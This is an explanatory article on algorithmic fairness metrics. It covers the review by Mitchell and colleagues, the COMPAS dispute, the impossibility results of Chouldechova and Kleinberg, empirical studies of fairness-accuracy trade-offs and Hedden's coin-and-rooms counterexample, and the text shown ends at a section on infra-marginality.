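# Can fairness metrics reveal trade-offs and motivate interventions beyond prediction?

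## What did Mitchell and colleagues say fairness metrics can do?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research about decisions based on predictions. For example, a bank lends to applicants it expects to repay, and a court releases defendants it expects to return for trial. Both will sometimes be wrong, and their mistakes may fall more heavily on one group than another. A fairness metric is a number or an equality that compares decisions, predictions or errors between groups, such as how often a tool wrongly marks Black and white defendants as high risk. Much of the field grew out of a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. Researchers soon had many metrics, some with several names.

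In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Shira Mitchell, Eric Potash, Solon Barocas, Alexander D'Amour and Kristian Lum aimed to catalogue definitions of fairness in one consistent notation, rather than propose a new one. They also wanted to set out the choices and assumptions that people make, often without saying so, before any metric is applied. They concluded that, at best, metrics can show when changing the predictions is not enough and the world itself has to change. They first posted the review as a preprint, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, in November 2018 and revised it in April 2020. The *Annual Review of Statistics and Its Application* published it under its new title in 2021.

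### A person, a score and a record

Suppose the police have arrested someone, and a judge must decide whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. In some American courts, the judge will have scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk assessment. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a project that supports courts in using such tools, describes the scores in *How the PSA Works*. They estimate the likelihood that the person will fail to appear in court, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent crime. According to APPR, the scores are based on nine factors concerning age, criminal history, the current offence and past court appearances. In most places, court staff look these up in local databases and software calculates the scores. The PSA gives a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a flag if the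 likelihood of a violent arrest is elevated. A locally written table then links the scores to conditions of release.

The prediction, the decision and the record are different things. The prediction is about what a person would do if released. The judge decides whether to release the person, attach conditions or order detention. The record later shows any missed court date or arrest, but an arrest is not the same as a crime, since many offenders are never arrested and some people who are arrested have done nothing. If the judge orders detention, the record can't show what the person would have done if released. Similarly, a lender predicts repayment, grants or refuses the loan, and learns about repayment only from people who received loans.

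Mitchell and colleagues describe both cases with five letters:

- **A** is the group a person belongs to, such as race or gender.
- **V** is everything the decision-maker knows about the person at the time, which may include A.
- **Y** is the outcome. Before trial, Y = 1 means rearrest; in lending, Y = 1 means repayment.
- **S** is the score, an estimate of P(Y = 1 | V), the probability of the outcome given what the decision-maker knows.
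- **D** is the decision. Before trial, D = 1 means detention; in lending, D = 1 means a loan.

A common rule sets the decision D to 1 whenever the score S reaches some threshold. Mitchell and colleagues chose the coding so that a decision counts as correct when D equals the outcome Y. As a result, equal false positive rates protect different people from different things in pretrial detention and lending, because D = 1 is bad for a defendant but good for a loan applicant. A false positive before trial is a person in jail who would not have been rearrested, while a false positive in lending is a loan to someone who defaults.

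### Reading the metrics from a table of counts

To complete a table of the tool's errors, we need to know what the people it marked for detention would have done if released. In a hypothetical trial run, with invented numbers, a court releases 1,000 defendants from one group, and the clerks record, without telling the judge, whom the tool would have detained.

| | Rearrested (Y = 1) | Not rearrested (Y = 0) | Total |
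|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (D = 1) | 210 | 140 | 350 |
| Not flagged (D = 0) | 90 | 560 | 650 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion matrix. The base rate, the share of the group with the predicted outcome, is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. Three other quantities matter for most of the argument about fairness:

- The true positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of rearrested people whom the tool flagged: 210 / 300 = 70%.
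- The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of people without a rearrest whom the tool flagged anyway: 140 / 700 = 20%.
- The positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | D = 1), is the share of flagged people who went on to a rearrest: 210 / 350 = 60%.

Even good reference works get the denominators wrong. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate as wrong flags divided by all flags. In the table above, that gives 140 / 350, or 40%, which is actually the false discovery rate. A figure in the published review by Mitchell and colleagues gives the false discovery rate as P(Y = 0 | D = 0), but the condition should be D = 1.

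A fairness metric requires tables for at least two groups and a view about which numbers should match. It also requires a reason for wanting them to match, because there is a respectable argument that a decision-maker with a good score needs nothing more. If the score is close to the true probability, every mistake of a given kind does equal harm, and harms and benefits add up across people, then applying one threshold to everybody maximises total utility, both overall and within each group. Mitchell and colleagues call this single-threshold fairness and treat it as the default. But the decision-maker picks both the score and the utility function, and either may be poor. The other metrics let an outsider check the result without first accepting those choices.

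**Separation** requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups, which means D (or S) is independent of A given Y. For the court above, the tool would also have to flag 70% of the people in the second group who were rearrested and 20% of those who were not. Separation is also called equalized odds, and the version that requires only equal true positive rates is usually called equal opportunity. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that separation comes closest to the view of the people being judged. A defendant who would not have been rearrested can fairly ask why someone from another group who also would not have been rearrested had a better chance of release.

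**Sufficiency** requires that the same decision, or the same score, go with the same outcome rate in every group, so that Y is independent of A given D (or S). In the example, 60% of flagged people and about 14% of unflagged people in the second group would also have to be rearrested. This is closer to the judge's view, since the judge sees the flag but doesn't know the outcome when deciding. In lending, sufficiency means that borrowers repay at the same rate whatever their group, and that applicants whom the lender refused would also have repaid at equal rates across groups. Mitchell and colleagues had these two lending illustrations the wrong way round in the 2020 preprint, but the published version has them right.

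**Calibration within groups** is a stricter property of the score, requiring that P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every score s and every group a. In each group, 30% of people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. Calibration implies sufficiency, and a sufficient score can be calibrated by relabelling its values. If each PSA score went with the same rearrest rate in every group, such as 35% for a score of 4, the scale would be sufficient but not calibrated, because its scores are not probabilities. Replacing each score with its rearrest rate would calibrate it. With plenty of representative, well-measured data and a flexible model, a developer who cares only about accuracy will get close to calibration anyway, so calibration is weak evidence that anyone worked on fairness. Calibrated scores can still produce unequal positive predictive values when a court converts them into a yes-or-no flag,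 because one group's flagged scores may be mostly just above the threshold while another's extend far above it.

**Demographic parity** ignores the outcome and requires equal decision rates, meaning P(D = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group. Since the tool flags 35% of the first group, it must also flag 35% of the second. There are reasons to use this metric, even though it can look crude. Detention harms people whether or not they would have been rearrested. Detentions are also easy to count, while the outcome may be missing or badly measured. And a critic may regard the link between group and outcome as the injustice, even where the data describe it correctly.

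No tool can satisfy both separation and sufficiency except in special cases, such as equal base rates or perfect prediction. Much of the discussion of trade-offs starts from this result.

Besides these group comparisons, the catalogue includes definitions that require similar individuals to get similar decisions, which means that someone must first say what makes two people similar. Others are causal and depend on what the decision would have been had the person's race or sex been different. Mitchell and colleagues add that people can use causal tools to look for places to intervene earlier, instead of using them to define fairness at the moment of decision.

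### What has to be settled before anyone can compute a metric

With two groups, a yes-or-no outcome and a yes-or-no decision, separation, sufficiency and demographic parity all depend on eight counts, four from each group's table of decisions and outcomes. Two courts with the same eight counts score the same on all three metrics, however much they differ otherwise. Much of the review is about those other differences.

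The most basic choice is the *goal*. A bank may want profit, and a court may want fewer people in jail without more crime, but the people affected may want something else. More data will not settle that disagreement. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2019) list the choice of a goal first in their talk slides, *Prediction-based decisions & fairness*. Even people who agree on a goal tend to reduce it to something measurable. A college that admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades ignores most of what a college is for. A judge might also consider how detention would affect a defendant's children, which is not part of Y.

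Fairness metrics also depend on the population being scored. Courts score people who have been arrested, and lenders score people who apply. If the police target one neighbourhood, or a loan officer discourages some customers from applying, the unfairness happens before anyone is scored. A tool can pass every fairness test among arrested people without correcting the unfair policing.

The *decision space* is the set of available actions, such as release, bail or detention for a court, or granting or refusing a loan for a lender. Using these actions equally across groups does not make any of them acceptable. A court could, for example, set unaffordable bail at the same rate for every group. Courts and lenders also have options that the standard formulation leaves out. A lender could change the interest rate or other terms instead of refusing a loan.

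Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. The review cites legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on Black women whose employment discrimination suits failed. They could not show sex discrimination, because white women had not suffered it, or race discrimination, because Black men had not. Separate audits by race and by sex could likewise miss discrimination against Black women.

Standard evaluations also make three assumptions about how decisions combine. They evaluate each person's decision separately, although refusing a loan to one family member may affect whether another can repay. They treat people symmetrically, so turning down a student who needs money for a degree counts the same as turning down someone who wants a holiday home. They also treat all decisions as if they were made simultaneously, in one batch.

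That leaves the data and the moment in time. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the data under the heading of the statistical learning problem, although people often say that sampling bias, societal bias and change over time lie "outside the learning problem". They argue that people who evaluate fairness usually take that problem as already set up. In its narrow form, the problem is to find a function of V that approximates P(Y = 1 | V), given a sample of past cases. A developer can do this well without encountering any of the following difficulties.

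Sampling bias is a mismatch between the people in the sample and the people the court or bank will apply the model to. Courts see rearrests only among defendants they released, and banks see repayment only among customers they accepted; researchers call this the selective labels problem. A model may fit the sample well but predict poorly for everyone else, and the court or bank can't detect this from the sample alone.

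Societal bias would remain even if the sample were perfect. Where employers pay women less, figures on applicants' incomes can be accurate and representative, with no statistical error, and a lender who relies on them will still carry the pay gap into its lending. A more accurate model may only reproduce that gap more faithfully.

The formulas leave out change over time because the sample describes one fixed distribution. They do not account for how today's decisions may affect later applicants, for example by damaging someone's credit record or by changing how people behave once they know whom the police are watching.

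### The closing claim

In their review, Mitchell and colleagues say that fairness metrics can, "at best", illustrate when changes to prediction-based decisions will not produce different outcomes and when "interventions are necessary to bring about a different world". They add that recognising trade-offs does not oblige anyone to accept them and can "spur us to think more creatively" about options other than prediction. Getting rid of the software would not avoid the trade-offs, they point out, because a judge who decides by guessing at future behaviour is also predicting, and the same arithmetic applies to the guesses.

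This contains three claims, and some are better supported than others. The claim that metrics reveal trade-offs rests largely on mathematics. Anyone who computes several metrics for the same tool can see which ones conflict, provided the counts are right.

The invented court illustrates the claim about insufficiency. Suppose the court raises its threshold, so that the tool flags 200 people instead of 350. Of those 200, 140 would be rearrested if released and 60 would not. The court now detains 80 fewer people needlessly but releases 70 more who will be rearrested. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs the two, but the number of people who would be rearrested if released is still 300. A better model could reduce both kinds of error, but even a perfect one would leave the court with 300 such people to detain or release. If the aim is fewer rearrests and fewer people in jail,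 somebody eventually has to reduce that number, which adjusting the score cannot do.

The example also shows that the claim depends on a goal, because a metric marks a limit only relative to an outcome people have decided they want. A court that wanted only equal false positive rates could usually get them by setting different thresholds for different groups, so changing its decisions would be enough. The metric also doesn't identify the remedy, since the table would look the same whether the 300 reflected poverty, addiction, heavy policing, plain wrongdoing or any mixture of these.

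The claim that metrics can prompt interventions is about how people act, and it is the least secure of the three. The published review gives examples of possible pretrial interventions, such as decriminalising marijuana use so that the police arrest fewer people, paying for transport to court or for child care, and sending text messages about court dates. It also cites New Jersey, which all but abolished money bail. In the 2020 preprint, Mitchell and colleagues also mentioned drug counselling and help with finding work. These are sensible examples of options beyond prediction, but they do not include a case in which a court or legislature looked at a fairness metric, recognised the limits of prediction, and intervened as a result.

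The phrase "at best" should be read literally, as a limit on what metrics can contribute. Mitchell and colleagues make no claim about how often metrics reach that limit. They also grant that critics have "rightly" complained that numerical definitions can narrow attention to the decision procedure and away from the conditions that sustain inequality. They reply that putting a problem in numbers forces people to state what they are treating as background, which makes it possible to argue about whether it should be treated that way. Their claim requires only that a metric can signal that something needs looking into, not that the metric *is* fairness. Philosophers disagree about the stronger view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that a particular equality is necessary for fairness, while others hold that a disparity is only a reason to suspect unfairness.

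Barocas later made the point about prediction more forcefully in a paper with Wang, Kapoor and others (2023). They examined what they call predictive optimization, a class of decision systems built on predictions about individuals. The first recurring shortcoming they list is that "good predictions may not lead to good decisions".

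## How do the metrics reveal trade-offs?

The conflict between separation and sufficiency became widely known in 2016 through the argument over COMPAS, a risk score developed by Northpointe (now Equivant). Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the software labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

In May 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, and the same counts support both statements.

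### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They kept the pretrial cases, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years. They treated any score above "low" as a flag. For the 6,150 Black and white defendants in the final comparison, the counts give these rates:

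| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51% | 966 / 2,454 = 39% |
| Share flagged | 2,174 / 3,696 = 59% | 854 / 2,454 = 35% |
| True positive rate | 1,369 / 1,901 = 72% | 505 / 966 = 52% |
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |

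ProPublica based its case against COMPAS on error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had labelled 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants low risk. When the reporters counted only the "high" label as a flag, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged, so the disparity did not depend on the lower threshold that some critics objected to.

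Northpointe based its case on the last row. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Of the people COMPAS flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so a judge could interpret the flag in much the same way for either group. According to Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), several academics also defended COMPAS, arguing that the proper test is sufficiency, not equal error rates.

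COMPAS's yes-or-no flag did not quite satisfy sufficiency, because among the people it did not flag, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) explains that a processing error left too many people with new arrests in ProPublica's data, which raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The predictive values in the table are therefore too high, but the error hardly affects the false positive rates, on which ProPublica's main finding depends.

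### Why the false positive rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. Her argument relies only on the counts in a confusion matrix.

Take a group of n people with base rate p, so that pn of them have the outcome. The tool flags a share TPR of those people, which makes TPR × pn correct flags. If a share PPV of all flags are correct, then for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)n people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

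FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

This identity holds for any yes-or-no decision with at least one correct flag, regardless of how the tool works or why the base rates differ. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, the last two factors are equal, so any difference in base rates produces a difference in false positive rates.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants each have base rates of new arrest of 50% and 30%. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who would have a new arrest, and 60% of its flags are correct.

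| | 50% group | 30% group |
|---|---|---|
| People who would have a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| All flags (60% correct) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People who would have no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

The 50% group has more wrong flags because it has more flags overall, and those wrong flags fall on fewer people, because fewer in that group avoid a new arrest. A defendant who would not have been arrested again is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in that group.

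The court can equalize the false positive rates only by making another metric unequal. To raise the 30% group's false positive rate to 40%, the tool would have to wrongly flag 280 of the 700 people. With 180 correct flags as before, its positive predictive value for that group would fall to 180 / 460, or 39%. Alternatively, the court could flag far fewer people in the 50% group. To lower that group's false positive rate to 17% while keeping 60% of flags correct, the tool could make only about 129 correct flags, so its true positive rate for the group would drop from 60% to 26%.

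A more accurate tool would narrow the gap between the groups' false positive rates but not change their ratio. Suppose 90% of flags were correct in each group, with the true positive rate still at 60%. The false positive rates would fall to about 6.7% and 2.9%, a gap of 4 percentage points instead of 23. The ratio would stay at 2.3 to 1, because it equals the ratio of the two groups' odds, p / (1 − p), whenever PPV and TPR are the same in both groups. The difference would disappear only if every flag were correct.

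The same decomposition shows how much of the COMPAS disparity came from base rates. In ProPublica's file, Black defendants' odds of a new arrest were 1.63 times those of white defendants. If PPV and TPR had been equal across the two groups, the ratio of their false positive rates would also have been 1.63. The observed ratio was 1.91, mostly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who had new arrests. The identity makes some disparity unavoidable once PPVs are equal, but it doesn't justify every disparity in a tool's results.

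Chouldechova also calculated how a gap in error rates could affect defendants' penalties. If flagged people receive the maximum penalty and everyone else receives the minimum, the difference in average penalty between two groups of people who do not reoffend is the gap in their false positive rates times the range of penalties. With the Broward County rates and a range from 0 to 30 days, Black defendants without a new arrest would serve about six more days on average than white defendants without one. This calculation does not establish whether the tool is unfair.

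### The theorem about scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They combined calibration within groups with two further conditions:

- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
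- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions are looser than separation because they compare only averages. Even so, no score can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

Calibration and balance conflict when groups have different base rates, because calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate. For example, if people with the outcome score 0.7 on average and people without it score 0.3, a group with a 50% base rate has an overall average of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, as calibration requires. Balance requires the same two averages in a group with a 30% base rate. That group's overall average is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, but calibration requires 0.30. Other pairs of averages fail in the same way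 unless prediction is perfect, with everyone who has the outcome scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0.

When base rates are equal, the three conditions can all be met, but not automatically. Giving everyone the same score, equal to the shared base rate, would meet them but would be useless to a judge. Mitchell and colleagues call the two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction, "utopian". They point out that the two are very different, since the groups' outcomes may differ as much as before under perfect prediction. Green regards both as exceedingly rare.

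### Demographic parity conflicts with both

Demographic parity played little part in the COMPAS argument, but it conflicts with separation and with sufficiency too.

Suppose a tool satisfies separation by flagging 60% of people with the outcome and 20% of people without it in both groups. It then flags 40% of the group with a base rate of 50% and 32% of the group with a base rate of 30%. This 8-point gap equals the difference in base rates (20 points) times the difference between the true and false positive rates (40 points). The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the tool flags people with and without the outcome at the same rate, which would make its flags useless for predicting the outcome.

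No score can satisfy both sufficiency and demographic parity when base rates differ between groups. Suppose a tool flags 40% of each group, and the outcome rate among flagged people is the same in both groups, as is the rate among unflagged people. Then the groups' overall outcome rates must also be the same. Even a constant score fails sufficiency, because if the base rates are 50% and 30%, the same score corresponds to a different outcome rate in each group.

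Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) combine these results in *The Pokémon Theorem*, which states that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy more than one of demographic parity, separation and sufficiency. They trace the problem to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers studying educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of fairness and found that they could not all hold at once.

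The conflict between demographic parity and separation also has a minimum size. The gap in flag rates measures departure from demographic parity, and the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates measures departure from separation. For a yes-or-no decision, these two gaps must add up to at least the base-rate gap times the difference between the true and false positive rates within either group. The more the groups' base rates differ and the more informative the tool is, the more disparity there must be on one metric or the other.

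The title of their paper refers to another result. If the data for two groups differ in any way, even when base rates are equal, a model can pass every test on a finite list and still fail one that isn't on the list. This is a reason not to treat a passed audit as a guarantee of fairness, but a weaker reason than it may sound, because the proof counts any difference between the groups' data as a failed test, including differences that no one would regard as unfair.

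### Judges face the same arithmetic

These results apply to human decisions as well as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues allow any method of assigning scores and note that their conclusion applies equally to "a system of human decision-makers". For example, a judge might detain 500 people from one of the invented groups and 300 from the other. If 60% of the detentions in each group are correct, and the judge detains 60% of the people in each group who would otherwise be arrested, the false positive rates are 40% and 17%.

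The identity holds for any pair of yes-or-no variables, so it applies even to a judge who isn't trying to predict anything and detains people because of the seriousness of the charge. But the purpose of detention may affect whether the comparison matters. If that purpose were something other than preventing new arrests, a false positive by this definition would not necessarily be a mistake.

A risk tool produces a score for every defendant, including those the judge releases against its advice, while a judge working without one leaves only a record of decisions. Replacing the tool with unaided judgement can therefore make a conflict between metrics harder to see without reducing it.

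### How large are the conflicts between metrics?

The theorems rule out exact equality, but few people who run a programme would insist on it. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which scores can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their theorem doesn't specify how close to equal the base rates must be, or how close to perfect the prediction, if a court would tolerate a gap of, say, five points.

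In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) looked for combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value that were nearly equal across groups. With a tolerance of five points, they found many such combinations when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases by up to 20. They were more likely to find them when base rates were close to 50% and when the tool was more accurate.

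They then used five real datasets, covering exams in Ukraine, student grades in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes risk in Bangladesh and census records from the United States. For each of 32 combinations of a task and a group attribute, a program searched for a selection of people that approximately satisfied all three metrics without lowering the positive predictive value. In 29 of the 32, it found such a selection for at least one list size. One failure was the German exam in Ukraine, where the outcome was much more common among rural students (27%) than urban ones (9%). A similar gap between racial groups in American data on travel times was less of an obstacle, because those base rates were closer to 50%.

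This is good evidence that the impossibility results leave room for compromise, but the search program selected people using their true outcomes, which no court knows when it makes a decision. The search showed that a suitable selection existed, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would make it. The test is also easier to pass when few people are selected. A scheme that selects only 5% of people will usually have low true and false positive rates in every group, so the differences between groups, in percentage points, will also be small.

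In the invented example, whether all three metrics can fall within a five-point tolerance depends on the quality of the tool. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the original tool cannot meet it. Even if the 30% group's true positive rate rose by five points and its false positive rate were five points below the other group's, its positive predictive value would be 44%, against 60%. Now suppose a better tool flagged 60% of people with the outcome and 10% of people without it in the 50% group, and 65% and 5% in the 30% group. The positive predictive values would be 86% and 85%, so all three metrics would be within tolerance. But when rates are low, a tolerance in points can allow a large ratio between them. People without the outcome would still be twice as likely to be flagged in the 50% group, which was the form of ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS.

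COMPAS falls between these cases. Suppose Broward County had used separate thresholds to give both races a true positive rate of 62% and a false positive rate of 34%, roughly midway between the observed figures. With the base rates in ProPublica's file, 66% of flagged Black defendants and 54% of flagged white defendants would then have had a new arrest. This would have closed the 21-point gap in false positive rates but left a 12-point gap in positive predictive values. The two criteria still conflict, but their gaps need not be the same size, and a court could also have chosen thresholds between these two options.

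More recent work on mortgages shows the same pattern across models. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) trained five common types of model on American mortgage applications from 2021 and compared the results for Black and white applicants. They coded denial as the positive outcome, so a false positive is an application the model would deny but the lender approved.

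| Model | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 4 points | 19 points |
| Naïve Bayes | 5 points | 18 points |
| Logistic regression | 10 points | 18 points |
| Decision tree | 17 points | 14 points |
| Random forest | 43 points | 3 points |

Apart from one tie, each step down the table trades a larger gap in false positive rates for a smaller one in predictive values. The random forest, which also had the highest median accuracy, has the smallest gap in predictive values but the largest in false positive rates. The exact figures call for caution because the data can't show whether denied loans would have defaulted. Samad and colleagues assumed that every approved borrower would repay and every rejected applicant would default, so the errors they report are departures from lenders' decisions in 2021.

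All of these calculations assume fixed base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption. If people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule, a designer can in principle choose a rule that equalises both error rates and predictive values across groups.

### How much accuracy does fairness cost?

Whether fairness conflicts with accuracy is a separate question, which depends on how much accuracy a tool loses when it must meet a single fairness metric. The impossibility results do not establish the size of that loss, because a tool may satisfy one metric with almost no loss of accuracy and still violate the others.

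In theory, a single threshold is optimal when the score and the utility function are right, so adding a fairness constraint can't improve the decision. But real scores are estimates, and the loss from adding the constraint may be tiny.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured it in four settings where an organisation could help only a limited number of people or places:

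- mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, for 500 people at risk of returning to jail
- safety inspections of apartment buildings and other multi-unit housing in San Jose, California
- support for the 10,000 students in San Salvador at the highest risk of dropping out
- a hypothetical review service for 1,000 classroom projects at risk of missing their crowdfunding target.

The researchers chose the true positive rate as the fairness metric because the concern in such programmes is failing to reach people who need help. Disparities were large before any adjustment. In Johnson County, among people who would return to jail, the selected models reached white people at rates 40% to 100% higher than Black people. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group to equalise true positive rates on past data, kept the total number selected the same, and tested the thresholds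 on later data. The disparities shrank substantially, and the share of correct selections changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

This result is evidence against the assumption that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy, at least when an organisation is allocating scarce help. It doesn't contradict Chouldechova, because Rodolfa and colleagues equalised one metric without also requiring equal false positive rates or predictive values. The programmes they studied also offered benefits, whereas a pretrial flag can lead to jail.

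Another reason for optimism is that many models can be about equally accurate. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) connects this to American discrimination law, under which a plaintiff can defeat a company's justification by pointing to an alternative that serves the company's goals equally well with less disparate impact. If a lender has picked one of several equally accurate models, it can switch to a less discriminatory one without losing accuracy.

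The evaluations from 2026 are more mixed, and their results vary by method. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares bias mitigation techniques for image models and for models that combine images with text. Data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. Methods that add a fairness penalty during training had pronounced trade-offs. A carefully tuned ordinary model often did as well as the specialised ones.

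Matsui Smola and Smola measured how much predictive signal, defined as the difference between the true and false positive rates, is lost under exact separation. They used income data, American census data and the COMPAS data. In all 30 tests, separation reduced the signal only for the group whose outcomes were easier to predict, a difference that an average across both groups would conceal.

Adding a fairness constraint can also widen the gap it is meant to reduce. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a widely used method that sets separate thresholds for each group after training. The method was applied to eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, lending, health care and education. Where groups' flag rates had differed by more than 20 points, it reduced the gap in 9 of 14 cases. The gap also shrank in the other five when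 Narla excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on fresh data, which suggests that those failures were largely problems of measurement. Where the gap had been under 5 points, the method widened it in 3 of 4 cases. Four cases are too few to support a rule, but developers whose tools are already close to parity have reason to test a correction on new data before adopting it.

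## Is a conflict between metrics a conflict between values?

The impossibility results apply to any two groups with different base rates. If a court divided defendants into two groups by the first letter of their surnames, and one group had a higher rearrest rate, no useful but imperfect tool could satisfy both separation and sufficiency, yet nobody would call that a moral dilemma. A conflict between metrics is a conflict between values only if each metric tracks something that decision-makers owe to people. People disagree about which metrics meet this condition.

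### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) considers eleven criteria and argues that almost none of them is a requirement of fairness. Three apply to scores and eight to yes-or-no predictions, and they include calibration within groups, equal false positive rates, equal predictive values and demographic parity. A fair predictor cannot violate a requirement of fairness, so Hedden can refute a proposed requirement with a single predictor that is clearly fair but violates it.

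In his example, each person gets a randomly chosen weighted coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts that the coin will land heads if the score is above 0.5.

Hedden argues that this predictor is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms. It uses only the label, which is clearly relevant and is not a proxy for the room, and no other method has a better expected record.

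Now suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are as follows.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 10 / 20 = 50% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 12 / 20 = 60% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
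| True positive rate | 9 / 10 = 90% | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 3 / 10 = 30% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9 / 12 = 75% | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| All errors | 4 / 20 = 20% | 8 / 20 = 40% |

The predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria at once because it makes more mistakes in room B than in room A. Most coins in room A are fairly clear cases, while those in room B are all close to 0.5. Unequal base rates cannot be the reason, because half the people in each room are heads people.

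The predictor satisfies only calibration within groups, since a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of heads in either room. Hedden considers the predictor perfectly fair, so he concludes that the other ten criteria are not requirements of fairness and that violating them is not even partly unfair. In support of calibration, he briefly argues that if a score corresponded to different probabilities in different groups, using it would seem to amount to treating people differently because of their group. But he says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary for fairness, and he doubts that it is sufficient.

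If Hedden's argument works, it also undermines part of the defence of COMPAS. Northpointe relied on the predictive value of a flag, which in Hedden's example is 75% in one room and 60% in the other. A defender of COMPAS who accepts the argument has to rely on the calibration of the scores instead.

One objection is that nothing is at stake in the example. Hedden replies that we could attach payoffs to the predictions and the coin tosses without making anyone's treatment depend on their room. We could also replace the coins with real behaviour by randomly dividing a bank's applicants between two rooms. A calibrated score might have different error rates in each room, but the bank would not have wronged anyone because of their room.

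A more serious objection is that rooms are not like races. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* that the group in Hedden's example is causally irrelevant by construction. They would compare groups only if membership is a plausible cause of inequality in the prediction or the outcome. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, affects people's circumstances and behaviour, but replies that a single counterexample is enough. It is enough to refute the claim that error rates must be equal between any two groups, but it is less convincing against the narrower claim that they must be equal between groups with a history of oppression, because the example includes no such groups.

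Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi raised another difference in a paper that Hertweck (2023) summarises in *People are not coins*. The coin's label states that coin's own objective chance, whereas a risk tool's prediction about one person relies on data about other people. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, replies that a small change to the example removes this difference. Suppose all the coins from one factory run have the same bias, and someone labels each coin by observing others from its run. The predictor now infers each coin's bias from other coins, and it still seems fair.

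### One threshold, different error rates

The two rooms are an example of what statisticians call *infra-marginality*. Error rates and predictive values depend on everyone above or below a threshold, including people far from it. A court that detains everyone whose risk exceeds 50% applies the same standard to every group, but its error rates for each group also depend on how many people in that group have a risk of 20%, 60% or 90%.

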